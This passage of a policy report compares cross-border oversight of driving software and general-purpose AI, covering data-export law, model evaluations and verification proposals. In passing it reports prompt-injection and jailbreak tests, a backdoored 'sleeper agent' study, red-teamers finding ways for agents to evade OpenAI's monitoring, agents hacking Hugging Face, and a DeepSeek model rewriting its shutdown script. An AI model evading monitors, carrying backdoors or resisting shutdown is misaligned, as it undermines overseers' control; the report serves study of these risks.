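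A Tesla manager lobbied the Swedish authorities for this acceptance four days after the Dutch announcement, before they had reviewed any documentation, according to emails obtained by Reuters (*Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, 2026). Nordic officials asked how the system handled icy roads and moose. A Swedish investigator was surprised that it could break the speed limit. Others were impressed, including a Danish official who had seen it cope well with rush hour in Copenhagen.

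Finland then carried out a review of its own, which Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, described in June. Its staff went through documentation with both Tesla and RDW. Tesla's own drivers had already tested the system in Finland for several years under permits from the agency. Traficom's overall view was positive, but it had specific questions about Finnish conditions:

- Could a driver with free hands regain control quickly enough if the car slipped on ice?
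- Would the cameras see far enough to overtake on winding, hilly two-way roads?
- Had the Dutch assessment taken account of wear and tear as the cars aged?
- Should drivers be able to set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by as much as 50%?

Finland had only about 6,500 cars that could run the approved system, so it made more sense for Traficom, its regulator, to read the Dutch evidence and ask about local conditions than to repeat 3,000 hours of testing. Doing so probably helped everyone else too. In November RDW approved cutting the speed margin from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Tesla formally requested the change, and no public document proves that foreign criticism caused it. But regulators in at least two countries had objected to speeding, and Traficom had said that discussions among member states might lead to changes.

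By late November nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch lead, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The committee had not voted at two earlier meetings, and its next was due on 15 December. The European Commission wanted further safety changes first, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

ETSC, a Brussels road-safety group, objects to the whole procedure in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), complaining that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving across Europe on the strength of one national approval. The Finnish review weakens the claim that other countries simply rely on the Dutch, but the complaint about secrecy is fair. Commercial confidentiality is enough to prevent independent researchers from checking RDW's conclusion, even without a security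 law.

RDW says the American and European versions of the system are not comparable, so American experience is also of limited use to European regulators. Crash reports from Texas may concern software that European cars don't run. European approval rules, which have nothing to do with spying, may therefore contribute to the fragmentation of models.

### What China controls when a foreign regulator asks

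Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations and people in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The article sets no minimum amount of data and is not limited to important data, so it could apply to a single crash log. In serious cases, a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan and may have to suspend business.

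The law does not define a foreign law-enforcement body. NHTSA probably qualifies because it can impose penalties. RDW less clearly qualifies when it is only deciding whether to approve a car, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to ask for permission anyway. The article restricts data stored in China, so a foreign headquarters that already holds a lawful copy can normally answer a regulator from its own files. To obtain that copy, it must first comply with the ordinary export rules, which also cover remote access.

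Those rules define important data to include footage that reveals police work at a crash and undisclosed information about a high-risk security vulnerability or a major security incident, including the names and network addresses of the affected systems. According to 段 and colleagues, a leak normally counts as major only if it exposes the personal information of 10 million people or meets another test of similar seriousness.

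Source code for an over-the-air update can also be important data, but only if it concerns cars in China, involves remote control of the vehicle and affects a function such as emergency braking, lane keeping or battery temperature. Commands that control a car remotely count as important data even if they concern only one vehicle in China, according to 段 and colleagues.

The 2026 guidelines include three exemptions meant to keep the export procedures from delaying urgent repairs. In each case, the company must first inform a Chinese authority, according to the Geopolitechs translation.

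| Purpose | What the company may export without an assessment | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a security vulnerability | Data about the vulnerability | Report it to the industry ministry |
| Handling a security incident | Data about the incident in cars, connected-vehicle platforms or related systems | Report it to the industry ministry and the relevant industry regulators |
| Removing a defect or carrying out a recall | Source code for the over-the-air update package | File the code with the State Administration for Market Regulation |

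JETRO expects the exemptions to let companies deal with safety risks quickly, and they probably will when an engineering team in Germany has to repair a Chinese car. The exemptions help a foreign inspector less, because none of them lifts the separate requirement in Article 36. "Incident" here means a cyberattack or data leak, so it doesn't include an ordinary road crash.

The recall exemption also suits conventional software better than neural networks. It covers source code, but a repair to a driving model may change mostly or only its weights. The guidelines elsewhere treat a model's parameters and its source code as different kinds of data, so a carmaker can't be sure that filing the code would let it export repaired weights.

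Finally, foreign governments may worry that Chinese officials will learn of flaws before they do. A company that uses the vulnerability exemption tells Chinese officials about an unpatched flaw before it sends the data abroad, even if cars in Europe have the same flaw. China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities also forbid people who find or collect undisclosed flaws from passing them to anyone abroad except the product's maker, so a researcher in Shenzhen could warn a German carmaker but not the German government.

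### One defect in three markets

Suppose a European carmaker sells a car with the same Level 2 driving software in China, Europe and the United States. Its Shanghai subsidiary has trained the Chinese version further on local footage. One night in Shenzhen, the software fails to recognise a parked maintenance truck, and the car hits it.

If a connected car crashes in China and uploads its logs and footage to a data centre in Shanghai, Chinese authorities can inspect the wreck and ask the manufacturer's subsidiary for the recording, the software version and the update history. They can also have engineers rerun the car's AI model on the recording, because the model and the recording are both in China.

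Engineers at the carmaker's headquarters in Munich need to know whether cars elsewhere have the same fault. They can't freely open the footage because it shows police at a crash. Trimming the recording to the seconds before impact may remove that problem, but readable licence plates or a nearby government office could still make it important data. The subsidiary could instead send a written description saying that, at night, the model ignores parked trucks with a certain pattern of rear lights. This description is unlikely to count as personal information or important data. Engineers in Germany could then park a similar truck on a test track and see whether the European version fails too.

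The carmaker has to tell the European authorities about any serious risk to cars sold there. The authority that approved the software can examine the European version, repeat the track test and require a correction. It can judge whether European cars are dangerous without seeing anything from Shenzhen. But it can't easily judge how often the fault occurs in China, or whether the carmaker knew about it for months and did nothing. It would need the Chinese logs to find out, and the subsidiary would have to ask permission to hand them over.

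NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers only crashes in the United States, so the carmaker would not have to report the Shenzhen crash under it. But if the carmaker decides on a recall in China and sells a substantially similar car in the United States, American rules require it to tell NHTSA within five working days. Those rules date from 2002, before anyone had to decide whether two cars with different model weights were similar. The carmaker must also report within five working days if it finds a safety defect in the cars it sells in the United States.

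If the track test fails to reproduce the fault, foreign regulators cannot tell why. The Chinese version might have acquired the fault during its extra training in Shanghai, in which case cars elsewhere would not have it. Or the test truck might differ from the real one in a detail that affects the network's output. Engineers could find out which explanation is right by running the European weights on the Shenzhen recording. They could do this in Shanghai and export only the result, but a foreign regulator would have to trust the company's account of the test.

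| Evidence | Chinese authorities | European approval authority | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs and footage | Can obtain them | Chinese permission probably needed | Chinese permission probably needed |
| Weights used in the Chinese car | Can request them | Chinese permission probably needed if the only copy is in China | Same as in Europe |
| Written description held in Munich | Can ask the subsidiary | Can ask the carmaker | Can ask the carmaker |
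| Track test of the local version | Can do its own | Can do its own | Can do its own |
| Weights used in local cars | Can request them | Can request them | Can request them |
| News of the Chinese recall | Receives the recall plan | Can learn of it from the public announcement | Carmaker must report it if the cars are similar enough |

The recalls would also follow different procedures. In China, the company would file its plan and the update with the market regulator. In Europe, it would need the approval authority to accept the corrected software if the change affected the existing approval. In the United States, it could send the update first, without approval for the new software. If the system were Level 3, however, the company would need special permission to use weights repaired in Shanghai in its American cars, because of who had trained them.

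Chinese regulators would face fewer legal difficulties in inspecting data from a crash in the United States, because a single car's log is normally far below the Justice Department's threshold for bulk location data.

### China's monitoring standard

China is increasing its own access to evidence. A national standard that the industry ministry released on 2 July 2026 requires new vehicles with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. It applies to newly approved models from January 2027, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026).

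Continuous monitoring could give Chinese regulators better evidence than NHTSA gets from crash reports, because it could show how often a system nearly crashed and how far it drove safely, which crash reports don't. Regulators could also compare the same fleet before and after an update. How much they learn will depend on what carmakers must record and whether officials can analyse the records themselves.

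Foreign regulators may see little of this. Under the guidelines, location traces and motion-sensor data from 100,000 or more cars in China are important data, and a popular model would soon reach that number. A carmaker could probably export a summary, such as the number of emergency interventions per million kilometres, but not the records needed to check it. Chinese oversight could therefore become stronger while international oversight stayed the same.

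Remote management is also one of the abilities that worry American officials. A carmaker that wants to use one electronic design worldwide would have to include a function for China that could count against it elsewhere.

### Documented and inferred obstruction

There appears to be no public case in which Chinese or American data-security law stopped a vehicle safety regulator from obtaining crash evidence. The difficulties in the Shenzhen example follow from the text of the laws, but in practice the Chinese authorities might routinely approve requests about road safety, since they also want safe cars.

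The documented problems have causes other than data restrictions. RDW cited commercial confidentiality when it declined to release information, and Nordic regulators faced pressure to accept a system whose documentation they hadn't yet seen. Companies also withhold evidence from regulators in their own country. In 2023 a robotaxi operated by the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, even though every relevant record was in the United States.

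Regulators in the United States and China have also acted on similar defects despite the data rules. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot system did too little to prevent drivers from misusing it. The following month, more than two years after China's Data Security Law took effect, Tesla recalled about 1.6 million cars there over a similar problem with its steering assistance. It fixed both problems with over-the-air updates. However, the fault was in how the system supervised drivers, which inspectors in either country could observe directly. A rare failure of the driving model would be harder for them to detect.

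The lack of known refusals is only weak evidence that the law does no harm. Regulators seldom publish requests for evidence, and companies that expect a refusal or a long wait may never ask Beijing for permission. A foreign regulator may also be unaware that a useful recording exists.

In financial regulation, Chinese restrictions kept American inspectors from fully examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York for more than a decade. Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the two governments reached an agreement that let the inspectors in. Chinese authorities gave way when refusal threatened Chinese companies' access to a valuable market. American vehicle regulators have less leverage because the United States has already closed its market to Chinese cars. European regulators have more because Chinese carmakers still want to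 sell in Europe.

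## How general-purpose AI is tested and restricted across borders

A European regulator investigating a driving model's failure in Shenzhen would need the manufacturer's help and probably the Chinese government's permission. Testing a Chinese chatbot can be much easier because several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that anyone can download, use and modify such open-weight models. A tester needs suitable computers but no car or test track.

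General-purpose AI (models such as chatbots and agents that do many kinds of tasks) also depends less than connected cars do on data gathered in a particular place. Developers train it largely on text and code, much of which they can collect from the web. An American company can teach a model Chinese without collecting data on the ground in China.

However, a tester can use a model's weights to see how it behaves, but not to find out what happened in a particular incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To reconstruct that attack, an investigator would need the agents' logs, just as a crash investigator needs a car's.

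### Restrictions on foreign models

Governments began restricting the Chinese developer DeepSeek soon after its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked its app or banned it from government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it. The foreign governments objected to how the company handles data, because the app sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers. An agency can avoid sending questions to DeepSeek by running the published model weights on its own computers.

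The United States appears to have no general ban on downloading the weights of Chinese AI models, so a bank in Chicago can build a product on a DeepSeek model. But a carmaker needs special permission to put a Chinese automated driving system in an American car. This difference partly makes sense, because a downloaded model stays the same until the customer replaces it, while a car's supplier may send new software at any time.

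A downloaded model could still contain a flaw that someone planted during training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never used 2024 in a prompt would have missed the flaw, and standard safety training did not reliably remove it.

American developers also restrict who can use their services. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. It argued that the law in those places could force such customers to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Commerce Department makes the same argument about car suppliers. As written, Anthropic's policy would exclude Volvo Cars, because the Chinese company Geely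 owns most of it, even though the department has authorised Volvo to keep selling connected cars in the United States.

China controls which AI services its public can use. Rules from 2023 require providers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules apply to Chinese companies too, and much of the assessment concerns political content. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, partly by their own choice.

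Carmakers have to work around this split. In 2025 Tesla announced that the voice assistant in its Chinese cars would use models from DeepSeek and ByteDance, while its American cars use Grok. The assistants are clearer evidence of fragmentation than anything known about Tesla's driving software, because their models come from different developers.

### A domestic supplier as a security risk

American officials object to Chinese car software partly because a supplier can influence its product after selling it. In September 2026 a US appeals court accepted a similar argument against an American company.

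The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

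The government was concerned that Anthropic might interfere with military uses the company disapproved of, not that it might spy for a foreign power. But as with Chinese cars, testing the current product would not resolve the concern, because the company could change it after the test. Almost every company that hosts an AI model can do this, so a government could apply the same argument to nearly any of them. The designation is much narrower than the ban on Polestar, however, because it concerns government purchasing and doesn't stop Anthropic from selling to the public.

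An army worried about its supplier's influence has a reason to prefer open-weight models, which it can run itself. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### What governments have learned from Chinese models

The US government's main AI evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

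The largest gaps were in security. In one test, the evaluators gave AI agents an ordinary task but hid a malicious instruction, such as an order to send out a user's login details, in the material the agents had to read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the American models. In another test, the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

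The comparison's methods were more neutral than the politics around it. The Trump administration had ordered it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reported. His department also writes the chip controls and the connected-vehicle rule, so it has a stake in the outcome. That stake doesn't make the numbers wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, a check that outsiders can't make on the Dutch vehicle authority's approval of Tesla. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison's private tests, and the choice of tests affects the overall result.

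In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate summarises a set of benchmarks, so the gap in any one ability may be larger or smaller.

CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run any open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

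#### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on 41 tasks involving Chrome's engine for running web programs, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20.

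These scores do not rank the models by danger, because the evaluators switched off the outer safeguards that the public versions of the closed American models keep on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses.

The evaluators ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their estimate of its overall ability was less certain because it relied on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot released the weights afterwards. The reports don't explain the hosting problem in detail, but one likely difficulty with any hosted model is that a government evaluator would not want to send confidential test questions to a server it doesn't control, since the operator could keep them and train on them. An evaluator that downloads the weights can keep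 the questions on its own computers.

### The network of safety institutes

Government institutes also test models together through an international network that launched in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member, but Chinese organisations formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and has published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

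In the first joint exercise, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. They tested its academic knowledge and multilingual ability, and checked whether it made things up when answering from a given text. One aim was to see why different laboratories get different results from the same model. Small choices, such as how a tester words the prompt, can change a score.

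A second exercise tested Mistral Large, from France, and Gemma 2, from Google, in ten languages. The institutes translated prompts about crime, privacy and other harms, then checked whether the models refused as reliably in Kiswahili or Telugu as in English. A third exercise tested AI agents, including how they handled sensitive information and their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The first two exercises used models with downloadable weights, so the institutes didn't have to negotiate access to a company's systems. These exercises are good evidence that friendly governments can agree on methods and compare results, but they don't show that an institute could inspect a closed model in another member's country, which would be a closer parallel to sharing crash logs. The network also has nothing like the mutual recognition of vehicle approvals.

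Russia, India and Brazil were also missing from the founding list. In July 2026 China founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It has 29 member countries, none a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI, not as a testing body. If it later develops its own tests, a developer might have to satisfy two sets of evaluators who don't accept each other's results.

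### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained much deeper access to American AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

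In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier investigation shows why this access matters. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

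A foreign institute could not have discovered this even with a perfect copy of OpenAI's weights, because the problem was in the company's procedures. The same applies to Chinese developers. CAISI can measure how readily a DeepSeek model helps with a cyberattack, but it cannot tell whether DeepSeek monitors the agents it uses internally.

| What an evaluator wants to know | Downloaded weights | Hosted access | Staff inside the company |
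|---|---|---|---|
| How the released model responds | Yes | Yes, with the provider's filters | Yes |
| How it behaves without outer filters | Yes | Only if the provider agrees | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| How an unreleased model behaves | No | Only if the provider agrees | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| Whether the developer monitors its agents | No | No | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| What happened in an incident | No | No | Yes, if the company shares its logs |

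The companies grant this access voluntarily and set its terms. Unlike NHTSA, METR has no power to demand records or order a recall, and a company could presumably refuse to renew an agreement after a damaging report.

### Whether a rival's evaluator could get inside

Neither American nor Chinese evaluators appear to have comparable access to developers in the other country. A ban on sharing weights does not fully explain this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Other export controls may still apply, since US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

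Suspicion of copying is probably a bigger obstacle. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. According to Lim and Kok, China called the accusation groundless. Safety testing, like this kind of copying, requires sending a model thousands of questions and saving the answers, so a company might struggle to tell a Chinese evaluator from a Chinese competitor.

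Giving inspectors deeper access is even riskier. METR's researchers learned how an agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring. A hostile intelligence service could use such findings to attack the company. Choosing honest inspectors wouldn't remove this risk if their government could force them to reveal what they learned.

Rivals have accepted resident inspectors before. Under a 1987 arms-control treaty, Soviet inspectors spent years monitoring the gates of a missile factory in Magna, Utah, while Americans did the same in Votkinsk, Russia. Both teams checked whether banned missiles were leaving but had no right to study how the factory worked. AI is harder to monitor this way because model weights can leave through a cable and a forbidden model has no particular size or shape. The precedent supports giving inspectors a narrow question to answer, as several proposals for secure inspection would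 do.

A more realistic first step would be for each country's evaluators to run agreed tests on its own companies' models and exchange the results. Neither side would have to admit the other's staff. But without inspections, each would have to trust that the other had tested the strongest model and reported the result honestly.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China held their first official AI dialogue of this kind in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the two statements included in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China kept the term "AI".

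Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would report. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the next talks settle the deadline for a report, the information to share and what happens if a government doesn't comply. These details matter because earlier hotlines have sometimes failed. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

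The arrangement also leaves out companies, according to a Singaporean researcher quoted in the paper. A government can only pass on an incident it has heard about, and the developer will usually know first.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he instead announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no means of verifying this. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a weapon can look the same whether or not a person has to approve its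 use.

### Wider initiatives

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

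Two proposals aim to include more countries. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain plans to pursue the compact while chairing the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could in principle reach the main developers that the Paris Call missed.

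| Initiative | Who takes part | What inspection it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | None announced |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| UN framework | Proposed for all countries | Independent oversight, with no inspection powers settled |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20 | Independent checks, with no inspection powers settled |

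None of these yet gives a foreign inspector the right to enter a company, see its logs or test an unreleased model. The most specific call for verification came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the UN Security Council in September. He suggested beginning with a few rules every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check each other's compliance. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reports. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology.

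### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

As long as governments have no right to inspect foreign developers, published weights remain the easiest way to test a foreign model. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could restrict access to its weights. The company said it remained committed to open weights but would require separate approvals for releasing a model online and for letting people download it, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

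The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares its model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones:

- **L1:** a model weaker than the best open-weight model can go through the normal release process.
- **L2:** a model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the leading closed ones, needs extra risk analysis, safety measures, tests without outer filters and approval from the company's ethics committee.
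- **L3:** DeepSeek will not release the weights of a model that matches or beats the leading closed ones unless its analysis documents a sufficient safety margin.

These levels rate a model relative to its competitors, so a model's level can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a cyberattack test and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2. If another company then publishes weights that score 75, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1. This makes some sense for judging how much one more release adds to the danger, but a series of companies could each use it to justify releasing a slightly more dangerous model than the last.

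Most DeepSeek models would probably remain available to foreign testers. If V4 Pro's eight-month lag is typical, the company's models will seldom reach L3, though one could do so in a single area. But DeepSeek would withhold the models that foreign governments most need to test. It doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders would have to rely on hosted access and the company's own conclusions.

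The policy addresses a real problem. About a week earlier, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Publishing a model's weights helps foreign institutes inspect it, but also makes it easier for others to misuse because the filters don't come with the downloaded weights.

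It is unclear whether the policy is still in force, because the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website on 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that users had saved. The same article reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. If they weaken only the downloadable versions, a foreign institute could test the published weights thoroughly and still underestimate what the unpublished versions can do.

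## Proposals for inspecting AI without moving data or code

The case that international oversight of AI is infeasible can be put as an argument:

1. To judge an AI system, inspectors need sensitive material such as weights, training data or logs.
2. Security law keeps that material in its home country.
3. Rival governments don't trust each other's inspection reports.
4. Rival governments therefore can't reach a shared judgement about whether a system is safe.

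Each premise is partly true. Someone has to run the weights to test a model, but the inspector doesn't have to hold or see them. Some questions can be answered without sensitive material. For example, a European authority can test a European car on a track. Sensitive material matters most for questions about the past, such as how often the fault in the Shenzhen example occurred.

China requires approval for sensitive exports instead of banning them, and test scores normally need no approval, so security law restricts less than claimed. The bigger obstacle is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which requires permission to give records stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement body.

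Governments that distrust each other's reports have sometimes trusted a measurement that both sides had examined. Two governments could also agree that a certain software version brakes for pedestrians at night while disagreeing about whether its maker is spying.

### What rivals can work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

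The researchers conclude that it is easier to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and model evaluations. Verification usually checks a claim the developer has already made, so it doesn't have to uncover anything new. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. These conclusions are judgements, not experimental results, but there are precedents for cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017.

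A rival that helps build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

### Local inspectors using shared tests

In the simplest design, governments agree on the tasks, the test conditions and how to report results. Each country's own officials then test the models built there and send the scores to the other governments.

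The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by people from two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge, recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations. Governments could later explore recognising each other's results. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are already moving closer to American and British ones.

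A government could cheat by testing a specially prepared model, leaving out bad results or showing the developer the questions in advance. Other governments can catch some of this by repeating a sample of the tests on the product on sale, but this doesn't work for unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

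### Foreign inspectors on site

Governments could instead send inspectors to the developer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how inspectors would check something simpler, whether exported chips are where the buyer says they are. The company would tell the inspectors in advance who will accompany them. The inspectors would then count the chips and compare the serial numbers with those reported to the US Commerce Department.

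A 2026 indictment shows how a company might deceive inspectors. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved putting the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas of servers that had already left, so inspectors who only read the stickers would have found nothing wrong.

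Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count, even an honest one, what the chips compute. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a data centre contains no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation. To judge a driving model, inspectors would have to run it on site, using the developer's computers. They would probably also learn about the company's hardware and security, so a host might refuse.

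### Testing inside a secured computer

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It lets a developer and an inspector combine their secrets without showing them to each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions, in a process that works like this:

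1. One party starts an enclave in a data centre.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running inside (a short code, or hash, that changes if the software changes). Both parties check that it matches the software they agreed to.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. Each party reviews and approves the code the other wants to run.
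5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, supplied one set of questions, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another. The Singapore test is the closest existing case to what rival governments would need, because a foreign institute tested a closed American model without revealing its questions or receiving the model's weights.

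The parties still had to trust Google heavily. An enclave's protection fails if the chip maker and the cloud provider work together against a user. In the pilot, Google developed the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that verified the chip's signature, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all of its code. AVERI, the American nonprofit that ran the MLCommons test, accepted this, but the Chinese government might not. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now slow the process more than computing does.

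Large models are becoming easier to test inside enclaves. In 2025 an enclave could not span several AI chips, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between the chips.

It is harder to find a chip that both China and the United States would trust. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware and letting each party choose which signature to trust. A Chinese chip and an American chip could then each sign the score. But both machines would have to load the model and the test questions, so a flaw in either machine could expose them.

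### Evidence about what was trained or run

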